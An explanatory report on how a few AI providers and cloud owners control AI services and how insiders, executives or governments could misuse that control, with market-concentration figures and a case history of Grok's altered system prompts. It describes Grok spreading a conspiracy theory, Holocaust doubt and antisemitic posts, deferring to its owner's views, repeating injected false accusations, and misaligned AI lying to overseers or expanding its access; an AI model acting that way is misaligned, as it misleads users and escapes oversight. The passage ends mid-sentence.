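# Concentrated control of AI services and the risk of misuse by the providers themselves

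## What an AI provider controls and who could misuse it

An AI provider is an organisation that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it, or that owns the computers on which the model runs. OpenAI runs the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic runs Claude, and Google runs Gemini. Most people use these models without having a copy of them. They type into a website or app, or write software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and a data centre returns the answer. A few companies run most of the models used this way, and a few companies, including some of the same ones, own most of the computing power that the models run on.

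### The path of a request

Suppose a lawyer pastes a draft contract into ChatGPT and asks which clauses look risky. Encryption protects the text from eavesdroppers in transit, but the provider's machines have to work on the plain text, so the provider receives it in readable form, linked to the lawyer's account.

The provider's software then builds a longer document around the question. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually never sees, goes at the top. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks the parts of this document by who wrote them. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. When they conflict, system messages override developer messages, which override user messages. "Root" rules rank above all of these. They come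 only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026, but Zvi Mowshowitz found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the ranking stayed fundamentally the same.

The lawyer sees little of this. OpenAI says that users may not know that system or developer messages exist, and that developers who build on the API may not know about the system messages either. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software drops part of it, and the user may not know which part.

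Editing the system prompt is the easiest way to change what a model does. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares Anthropic's published prompts for two successive versions of Claude. The newer prompt had a long section forbidding the model to reproduce lyrics or draw well-known characters, and it appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. When Willison asked for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, the model refused in almost exactly the words of an example in the prompt.

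Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts. Its *System prompts* page gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

The request may next pass through classifiers, programs that flag certain kinds of content. Anthropic put classifiers in front of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, they flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities into another model, and building cutting-edge AI. Fable 5 then either refuses or hands the request to an older, less capable model, and the user sees a message about the switch. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involved no such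 switch. The switch does not depend on the message, so a provider could send one customer's questions to a weaker model without telling the customer.

The text then reaches the model itself, which consists mostly of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts a huge body of text well. A later, smaller round called post-training shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. Both rounds, and every answer the model later gives, require compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it, or train it further in any direction they choose.

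Because most refusals come from post-training, a provider can also keep versions of a model without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, describes tests on several "helpful-only" versions, from which the company had removed safeguards and other training against harmful behaviour. Such versions are useful for testing because testers can learn little about, for example, a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them. But the provider then has a model on its own systems that will help with requests the public version refuses.

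Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The provider can read all of it, but the customer gets only a summary or nothing, which OpenAI says is partly for competitive reasons. The answer then goes back to the lawyer's screen, perhaps through another filter, and a log may keep the contract, question, reasoning and reply. Contractual terms and privacy law limit what the provider may do with that log, but the lawyer has no way to look at it.

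If the provider rents its computers from a cloud company, that company's machines hold both the weights and the lawyer's contract in memory while the chips work. Some chips can seal off part of their memory even from the machine's owner, a feature known as a trusted execution environment. Among graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do much of the work in AI, only particular Nvidia hardware offers this feature. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) judge in *IMMACULATE* that adopting the GPU version widely would require a costly redesign of systems built on other AI chips, such as Google's.

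### Why a hosted service is hard to inspect

If the law firm instead installs software on its own machines, its engineers can keep a copy, confirm that the file hasn't changed, and watch what the software sends over the network. They can do much the same with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads code, but the firm knows which file it is running and what instructions come before each question.

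A firm that uses a hosted service can judge it only by its answers. Guo and colleagues call this a "trust asymmetry" and are concerned with ordinary commercial cheating. A provider might quietly serve a cheaper model or run the advertised one at lower numerical precision. It might also bill for more hidden reasoning than took place, which would leave no trace in the output.

Outsiders can try to identify a provider's model by sending it test questions and comparing the replies with those of the model the provider claims to run. *CertClaim* (2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. The tests compare against a single reference set-up, so an honest provider that only changes its system prompt can appear to be cheating. A model derived from the claimed one may also still resemble it more than any other model, and so pass. The second error is the worrying one for provider-side misuse, because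 a secretly retrained copy is a derived model.

Guo and colleagues propose something stronger. The provider commits in advance, by cryptographic means, to one particular model. An auditor then sends queries that look like any customer's and afterwards demands proof that this model produced the replies. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check exposes a dishonest reply only 1% of the time. Each audit then has a 0.001 chance of success, and the number needed for a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once is

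N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

which is trivial for a service that answers billions of requests a day. The arithmetic depends on the cheating being common, however. If the provider tampers with one request in a million, the same formula gives about 300 million audits. Guo and colleagues also assume a provider that cheats to make money, and they set aside attacks that cost it extra computing. That is reasonable for catching a company that cuts corners. Somebody who wanted to feed bad advice to one law firm would touch very few requests and wouldn't mind the electricity bill.

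### Who could do it

Misuse from inside a provider takes three forms, and what separates them is who made the decision.

Insiders, meaning anyone with legitimate access to the provider's systems, from a contractor to the chief executive, may break the rules. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists misusing, stealing and maliciously altering an internal model as things an insider might do. Insiders may also have better tools than anyone outside. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Helpful-only versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, add to insiders' advantage.

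The provider's leaders, or a government with power over them, may also order or permit harmful use. Such authorised misuse need not break any internal rule. Access controls and alarms do little to prevent it, because the people who would respond to an alarm gave the instruction. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, recommends securing unrestricted models even against senior executives. This is an unusual request to make of a company's security team, since those executives set its budget.

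The third form is commercial. A company may use its market position against customers who can't easily leave, or rivals who depend on it, by lowering quality, raising prices or withholding access. Much of this can happen in the open, and some of it is legal. The company's motives are also hard for outsiders to judge. The system card for Fable 5, as quoted by Interconnects, justifies the safeguards on building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, by citing the danger of speeding up AI development overall. That may well be the whole reason, but the safeguards would hinder a competing developer whether or not it is.

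Misuse by outside customers has had far more attention than misuse by providers. A fraudster who wants a model to write scam letters has to get past the system prompt and the filters, is recorded in the logs, and can lose the account. An insider may be able to switch off these safeguards. Providers' own lists of risks have a similar emphasis. As Mowshowitz sets them out, the sources of risk in OpenAI's October 2026 Spec are manipulation by third parties, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers, but not harmful instructions from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) does point to a commitment never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, though users are poorly placed to verify it.

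An AI system might also cause harm through misalignment, meaning that it pursues goals nobody gave it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares such a system with a rogue employee, because both might lie to their overseers or secretly expand their own access. Delaney and colleagues find that either could be behind sabotaged research, large-scale attacks and stolen model weights. Their scheme for reporting risks still separates the two, because evidence about a person's motives comes from vetting and security records, while evidence about a model's comes from tests of its behaviour. Making models more obedient would help against misalignment, but it would not stop a person at the provider from ordering a model to do harm, and may make such misuse easier.

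### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The three classic aims of information security help classify what a provider could do to its customers. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who shouldn't have it, so an employee who copies the lawyer's contract out of the logs violates it. Integrity means that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted. Someone could violate it by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal. For example, a coding model might write insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and customers can lose it without any attack. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive.

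Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider integrity more neglected than availability or confidentiality. Outages cost a provider revenue, so it has a strong incentive to prevent them, and the theft of weights has had at least some serious study. Tampering is harder to detect in a model than in ordinary code. A security tool can flag an altered line of code, but a behaviour trained into a model is spread through the weights and leaves no obvious mark. The revenue incentive also has limits, since it leads a provider to avoid outages that affect everybody but may not stop it from deliberately cutting off one customer.

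Traditional security definitions fit authorised misuse badly. The US federal standard *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* describes confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions" on access and disclosure. Under that definition, a search of customers' conversations may not count as a breach if the chief executive ordered it. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity more broadly, requiring a system to be free of "secret or unauthorized" modifications. The word "secret" covers changes that the chief executive approved but customers were never told about.

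The claim to be tested is that concentration makes misuse by providers more harmful and harder to check. It would be more harmful because one edited prompt or altered set of weights reaches everyone who relies on that provider, as users of xAI's chatbot Grok found in 2025, and because those people have fewer alternatives. It would be harder to check because there are fewer rivals whose answers would reveal a discrepancy, and because auditors may have nothing as capable as the system they are examining. Forethought expects hidden loyalties in a model to be especially hard to detect when its developer's technology is far ahead of its overseers'. Neither part of the claim is obvious, since a hundred small providers would have a hundred sets of employees with access to customers' contracts, and many of those firms couldn't afford much of a security team.

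## How concentrated AI services are, from chips to chatbots

A lawyer who asks ChatGPT about a contract depends on a chain of companies. Some make chips, some own the chips and rent them out, and OpenAI runs the model on them. Each stage is a separate market, and some stages give customers far more alternatives than others.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often summarise a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the results:

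HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Because shares are squared, a firm with 40% of the market adds sixteen times as much to the index as a firm with 10%. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

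Cloud rental is a convenient market to try it on, because the analysts at Synergy Research Group publish shares every quarter. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives their figures for July to September 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. That makes

26² + 19² + 16² + (2 × 4²) + 3² + (3 × 2²) = 1,346

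or the equivalent of about seven equal firms. Companies with around 1% or less hold the rest, and squaring shares that small adds very little. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so cloud rental falls well short. The three largest firms have even lost a little ground. They held 61% between them, against 63% a year earlier in TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*.

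However, this market includes a lot of ordinary web hosting and data storage. Synergy estimates that AI-specific services make up only about a third of it, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Shares of AI rental alone could differ, but the same three companies are almost certainly the largest AI clouds too, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates of who holds the world's AI chips.

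### Chips and their owners

Hardware makers have far fewer competitors. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores each stage of the supply chain on the same index. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that stage scores about 10,000. TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory (a score of 8,100). Three firms make all the fast memory that AI chips need (4,174). A single supplier, in practice Nvidia, sells about 86% of the processors themselves.

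Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the chain. This is a fair point about shortages and trade disputes, but it applies less well to misuse of AI services, because ASML never receives the lawyer's contract and can't edit a system prompt. Chipmakers influence AI services mostly by deciding who gets chips, and therefore who can become a provider.

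Nvidia's hold on the AI chip market may loosen now that Google sells its own AI chips, called TPUs, for use in other companies' data centres. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that these sales will grow from 0.3 gigawatts' worth of chips in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027. But buyers who use TPUs to reduce their reliance on Nvidia will become more dependent on Google, which also rents out compute and runs Gemini.

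Most of the finished chips belong to the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second. The estimates are rough. They leave out chips smuggled into China, for example, and an earlier Epoch AI newsletter put the five companies' share at about two-thirds.

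Computing capacity outside the five companies has grown even as their share has risen. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, over the period of Epoch AI's comparison, total capacity grew about eightfold and capacity outside the five companies grew about sixfold.

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, Meta about a tenth, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle another 36% between them. If these shares are right, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for ownership is roughly 1,200 to 1,500, depending on how the last three companies divide the 36%. The market would then not count as highly concentrated, even though five companies own most of the compute.

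### Renting from a competitor

The owner of a chip is often not the company that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

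| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they divide their chips between AI laboratories, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers, and outsiders have to guess the split.

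The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, so the five developers used roughly 38% of them. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, run smaller or open-weight models, or generate images and video. The companies behind the best-known chatbots use a smaller share of the world's compute than the hyperscalers own.

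Some companies that rent out computing capacity compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also sells access to its own model, Gemini. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis to train and run its own models. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google. An index of model developers counts these companies as independent rivals, although one may depend on another to stay online.

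Cloud companies also resell the models, which gives customers another place to buy the same model. For example, a firm can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has no operational control over that compute. Including it might raise OpenAI's compute total by about a quarter.

### Why figures for the model market disagree

Published estimates of concentration among the companies that sell access to models range from reassuring to alarming. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that a concentration index fell by 54% in three years. Akimitsu finds a much lower level of concentration a few months later, and adds two indices that count models instead of use.

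| Basis of the shares | Date | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated market shares of providers (Du) | Early 2023 | 4,558 |
| Estimated market shares of providers (Du) | Early 2026 | 2,086 |
| Use through the OpenRouter platform (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 1,149 |
| Frontier models released, by developer (Akimitsu) | 2025 | About 490 |
| Frontier models released, by country (Akimitsu) | January–July 2026 | About 5,539 |

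Some of the disagreement is only about labels. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" because its score of 2,086 is below 2,500, the US agencies' 2010 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, and Akimitsu uses the newer figure. By the current threshold, the market Du describes is still highly concentrated, which weakens Du's suggestion that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent.

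In Du's figures, the index fell by 2,472 points, entirely because OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. OpenAI's squared share fell by 3,069 points, from 4,225 to 1,156, while the other firms' combined contribution rose from 333 points in 2023 to 930 in 2026. The market has gone from a near-monopoly to having a few large firms, and the top four still hold 81%.

Akimitsu's lower figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. The largest provider had 19% of use there, and no other reached 16%. But people who choose such a service are unusually willing to switch, and many seem to be looking for cheap models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, says that Chinese models' share of enterprise use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026.

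OpenRouter's figures don't include people's use of the ChatGPT app or of Google's models through an employer's contract. OpenAI serves around a billion users, according to Epoch AI, and Google's Gemini app has also reached a billion, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). OpenRouter's shares may describe the choices open to a programmer fairly well, but they give little information about which AI services most people use.

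Du tries to measure the whole market, which is more relevant to misuse, but had no data on transaction volumes and estimated market shares from proxies. The figure of 2,086 is therefore less precise than it looks. An index of model releases is less relevant to misuse, because it counts a model that nobody uses as much as one with a billion users.

Customers who need the most capable model have fewer choices than the firm-level figures imply. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compared scores on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta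 ranked between the two.

### What favours the largest providers

Training a model costs a great deal, and answering one more question costs little. If training costs F, a provider has q customers, and serving each of them costs c, then the average cost per customer is

F/q + c

Du puts the cost of training a model between $1 million and $400 million. At $400 million, a provider has to recover $400 per customer if it has a million customers, but only $4 if it has a hundred million. Serving costs per request also fall with size, because chips run more efficiently when they process many requests together. A newcomer with an equally good model therefore starts at a disadvantage. The economists Korinek and Vipra, whom Akimitsu cites, see similar economies of scale in data and talent.

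Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a rough estimate that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it is growing three- to fourfold. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. In a shortage, companies that can commit billions of dollars in advance are likely to get chips first. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025.

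Epoch AI works through what could follow. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t

which gives about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and for good reason. Once two companies use most of the chips, they can't keep growing faster than chip production. But growth could slow for that reason only after the two had become far more dominant than they are now.

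Users' data may add to the advantage. A provider can see when people rephrase a question, reject a piece of code or give up, and can use those signals to train the next model. A better model then attracts more users, who produce more signals. Rivals can partly offset this advantage through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation.

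AI may also speed up AI research. A developer with the best unreleased model, and enough chips to run many copies of it, could improve its next model faster than competitors can. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training rather than serving users, which makes this more plausible. If the effect were already strong, developers with fewer chips should be falling steadily further behind, but the evidence for that is mixed.

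### What helps competitors and customers

AI prices have fallen quickly. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. In Du's data, a million input tokens cost $60 with GPT-3 in June 2020 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, in February 2025. Prices have halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and about every 1.5 years for mid-priced models.

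Prices for the most expensive models show no such trend. Du's curve of steady decline explains only about 3% of their variation, and they depend more on what customers will pay for a new capability. Competition can still lower them suddenly. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early model that reasoned before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then offered a comparable model, R1, for $0.55. Customers with routine work can probably find another supplier at a low price, but those who need the best model available have less protection.

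DeepSeek is also the clearest case of a successful entrant. By Du's estimate, it went from nothing to 13% of the market within 18 months. New companies are entering cloud rental too, but some of them already operate in other layers. Anthropic and SpaceX, which both develop frontier models, joined Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects consolidation because many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit.

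Open-weight models also limit a provider's power, because customers can run them without the developer's permission. How much protection they offer depends partly on how far they trail the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May 2026 gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

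Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, has a more recent figure. For each open-weight model, he counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open-weight model had passed it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

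On some tasks the lag is longer. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly in September 2026 and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Britain's AI safety institute had found four to seven months in cybersecurity that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the overall lag could reach nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and distillation has become harder. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so a provider's own staff may have a longer lead than these figures.

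The supply of open weights depends on companies that can decide to keep new models closed or restrict their use. Meta, once the best-known publisher of open weights, kept its newer Muse Spark model closed. According to @IT, Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest model.

Even with a permissive licence, a customer needs somewhere to run the model. Kimi K3 is too large to be practical on a firm's own computers, so most firms would have to rent space in a data centre, quite possibly from a hyperscaler. They would no longer depend on the model's developer, but they would still depend on the cloud company. A firm that wants to avoid both needs a model small enough to run on hardware it can buy. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models of up to a year earlier.

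## How one change at a provider reaches every user

Every customer's request to a hosted model passes through the same few components at the provider, so the model can change for all of them between one question and the next. An employee with the right access could edit the system prompt, retrain the model, adjust the filters, send requests to a different model, or change the sources the model searches.

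| What changes | People needed | Time to reach users | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One, if that person can get around review | Minutes | The text, if the provider publishes it or the model repeats it |
| Post-training | Probably several | Days or weeks | Only different answers |
| Filters | One or a few | Minutes for a simple rule, longer for a retrained classifier | Refusals, but not the rule behind them |
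| Choice of model | One or a few | Minutes | Often nothing, unless the app names the model |
| Retrieval sources | One or a few | Minutes to days | Cited links, but not the sources left out |

Misuse is well documented only for the system prompt, mostly in cases involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The other rows are estimates based on how such services work.

### How each change works

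Editing the system prompt needs no training run, and the new version applies as soon as the software loads it.

Post-training takes more work because someone has to prepare examples, run them on expensive chips and usually test the result, so more colleagues have a chance to notice something odd. Deploying the finished model is much quicker. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares nine companies' safety practices, Alibaba has tested a system for returning a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. A provider could presumably install a new version about as fast.

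A filter covers only the products it is attached to, so the same model can behave differently in two places. In January 2026, after Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised images, xAI blocked Grok's account on the social network X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. The Future of Life Institute records that people could still make such images in the Grok app.

A provider also chooses which model answers. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports a plan for Grok Bot, one of Musk's products, to use other companies' models. *Grok Bot and Claude* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), from a machine-run site that checks news coverage, found that the documentation was inconsistent about whether users could see which model had answered. If they can't, a change Anthropic makes to Claude could reach people who think they are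 using Grok.

Many chatbots also search the web or a database and add what they find to the model's input, which is called retrieval. Whoever controls those sources can change the answers without changing the model. xAI runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its model writes and edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, checked 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggested correction for more than three months. They don't know whether xAI had abandoned the project or was preparing a revision. They also cite a count of roughly 356,000 references to Grokipedia in AI answers, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million to Wikipedia. An outdated or slanted Grokipedia article can therefore reach other companies' users.

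### Two unapproved changes to Grok

In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out. He also said the system was working as it should (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). However, users caught the line only after it had gone live.

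The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder inferred that xAI might have retrained the model or adjusted how the software picks its words. Either is possible, but a routine update could have had the same effect without anyone intending it.

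At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt for Grok's account on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in unrelated conversations. One user asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player, and both got replies about the killing of white farmers. When users objected, Grok apologised and then went straight back to the subject. The problem lasted a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

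xAI said that the change was unauthorised, that it directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and that it broke company policy. Somebody had circumvented the review process for prompt changes, according to the statement as quoted by IT-Online. xAI didn't name the person or, as heise points out, explain how they had such extensive access. Some observers suspected that Musk was behind it, because he had often promoted the same claims. That would fit an order from Musk, but it would also fit an employee who shared his views or hoped to please him.

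The change also affected Grok's answers on subjects other than South Africa. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed this to the same change. The altered prompt reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". The Decoder suggests that Grok applied this instruction to a subject its author didn't have in mind.

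### Deliberate changes and their side effects

Other changes were company policy. When Grok called misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

The New York Times measured the effect of such edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok through its API, repeating them with system prompts that xAI had used at different dates (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. A version sold to businesses without those instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompt caused most of the slant. The prompt's effect was also imprecise,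 since about a third of the answers had moved to the left, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

One of the new instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, on 8 July, Grok was posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and later apologised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the company's account, in which an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July brought back old instructions by mistake and was live for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran experiments and concluded that three lines had together led Grok to echo extremist posts. These lines told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging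 way, like a human.

Outsiders weren't sure that this fully explained the behaviour. Ian Bicking objected that a small edit to the prompt doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism (quoted in Willison, 2026). Musk also partly blamed the underlying model, saying he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the foundation model (Maginative, 2025). These explanations are compatible, since the old instructions may have set off the behaviour and weak post-training may have failed to prevent it.

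Grok 4 was released that same week. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". When he asked whom "one" should support, it ran a broader search and compared both sides at length. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

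The system prompt did not tell Grok to consult Musk's views. Willison's best guess was that the model had information about who owned xAI and turned to the owner's views when asked for its own. He thought this was probably unintended. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If both are right, a model can favour its owner without being told to.

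### Whether xAI kept its promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did publish prompts, but incompletely. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison notes that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July posts, had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and he urged it to automate the updates. Later, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for several characters, including one told to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

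xAI then slowed its publication of system prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still described xAI as releasing its prompts regularly. The institute's 2026 index, with evidence up to early June, dates the last update to December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated tracker, also showed about six months without a change. In July 2026 xAI released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the system prompt, but that is a separate product. Even so, xAI and Anthropic were the only two of the nine companies in the index that had published any system prompts for their deployed models.

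The promise of stricter review is harder to check. The faulty July update went live less than two months after xAI made that promise, and the company didn't say whether anyone had reviewed the code. xAI also didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey about its internal practices.

Monitoring has a mixed record. xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July 2025, but the update still ran for 16 hours in total. In August 2026, users put false accusations against Musk in their X profiles and got Grok to repeat them in public. The posts disappeared quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, but xAI issued no formal statement.

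### Why a subtler change could escape notice

The Grok incidents were easy to spot. Grok's replies on X are public, so thousands of people could compare them. A reply about South Africa under a picture of a dog is obviously wrong, even to someone who knows nothing about South Africa. In February, users could read the line responsible in the prompt. Grok 4 displayed its searches and some of its reasoning, and Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a step that mentioned "alignment with Elon Musk's view".

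Someone who wanted to avoid attention could limit a change to private conversations, relevant questions or certain users. They could also train the behaviour into the model's weights instead of writing it into a prompt.

A small bias is also hard to tell from chance, because models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot recommends each of two election candidates half the time, and an employee raises one candidate's share to 51%. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about

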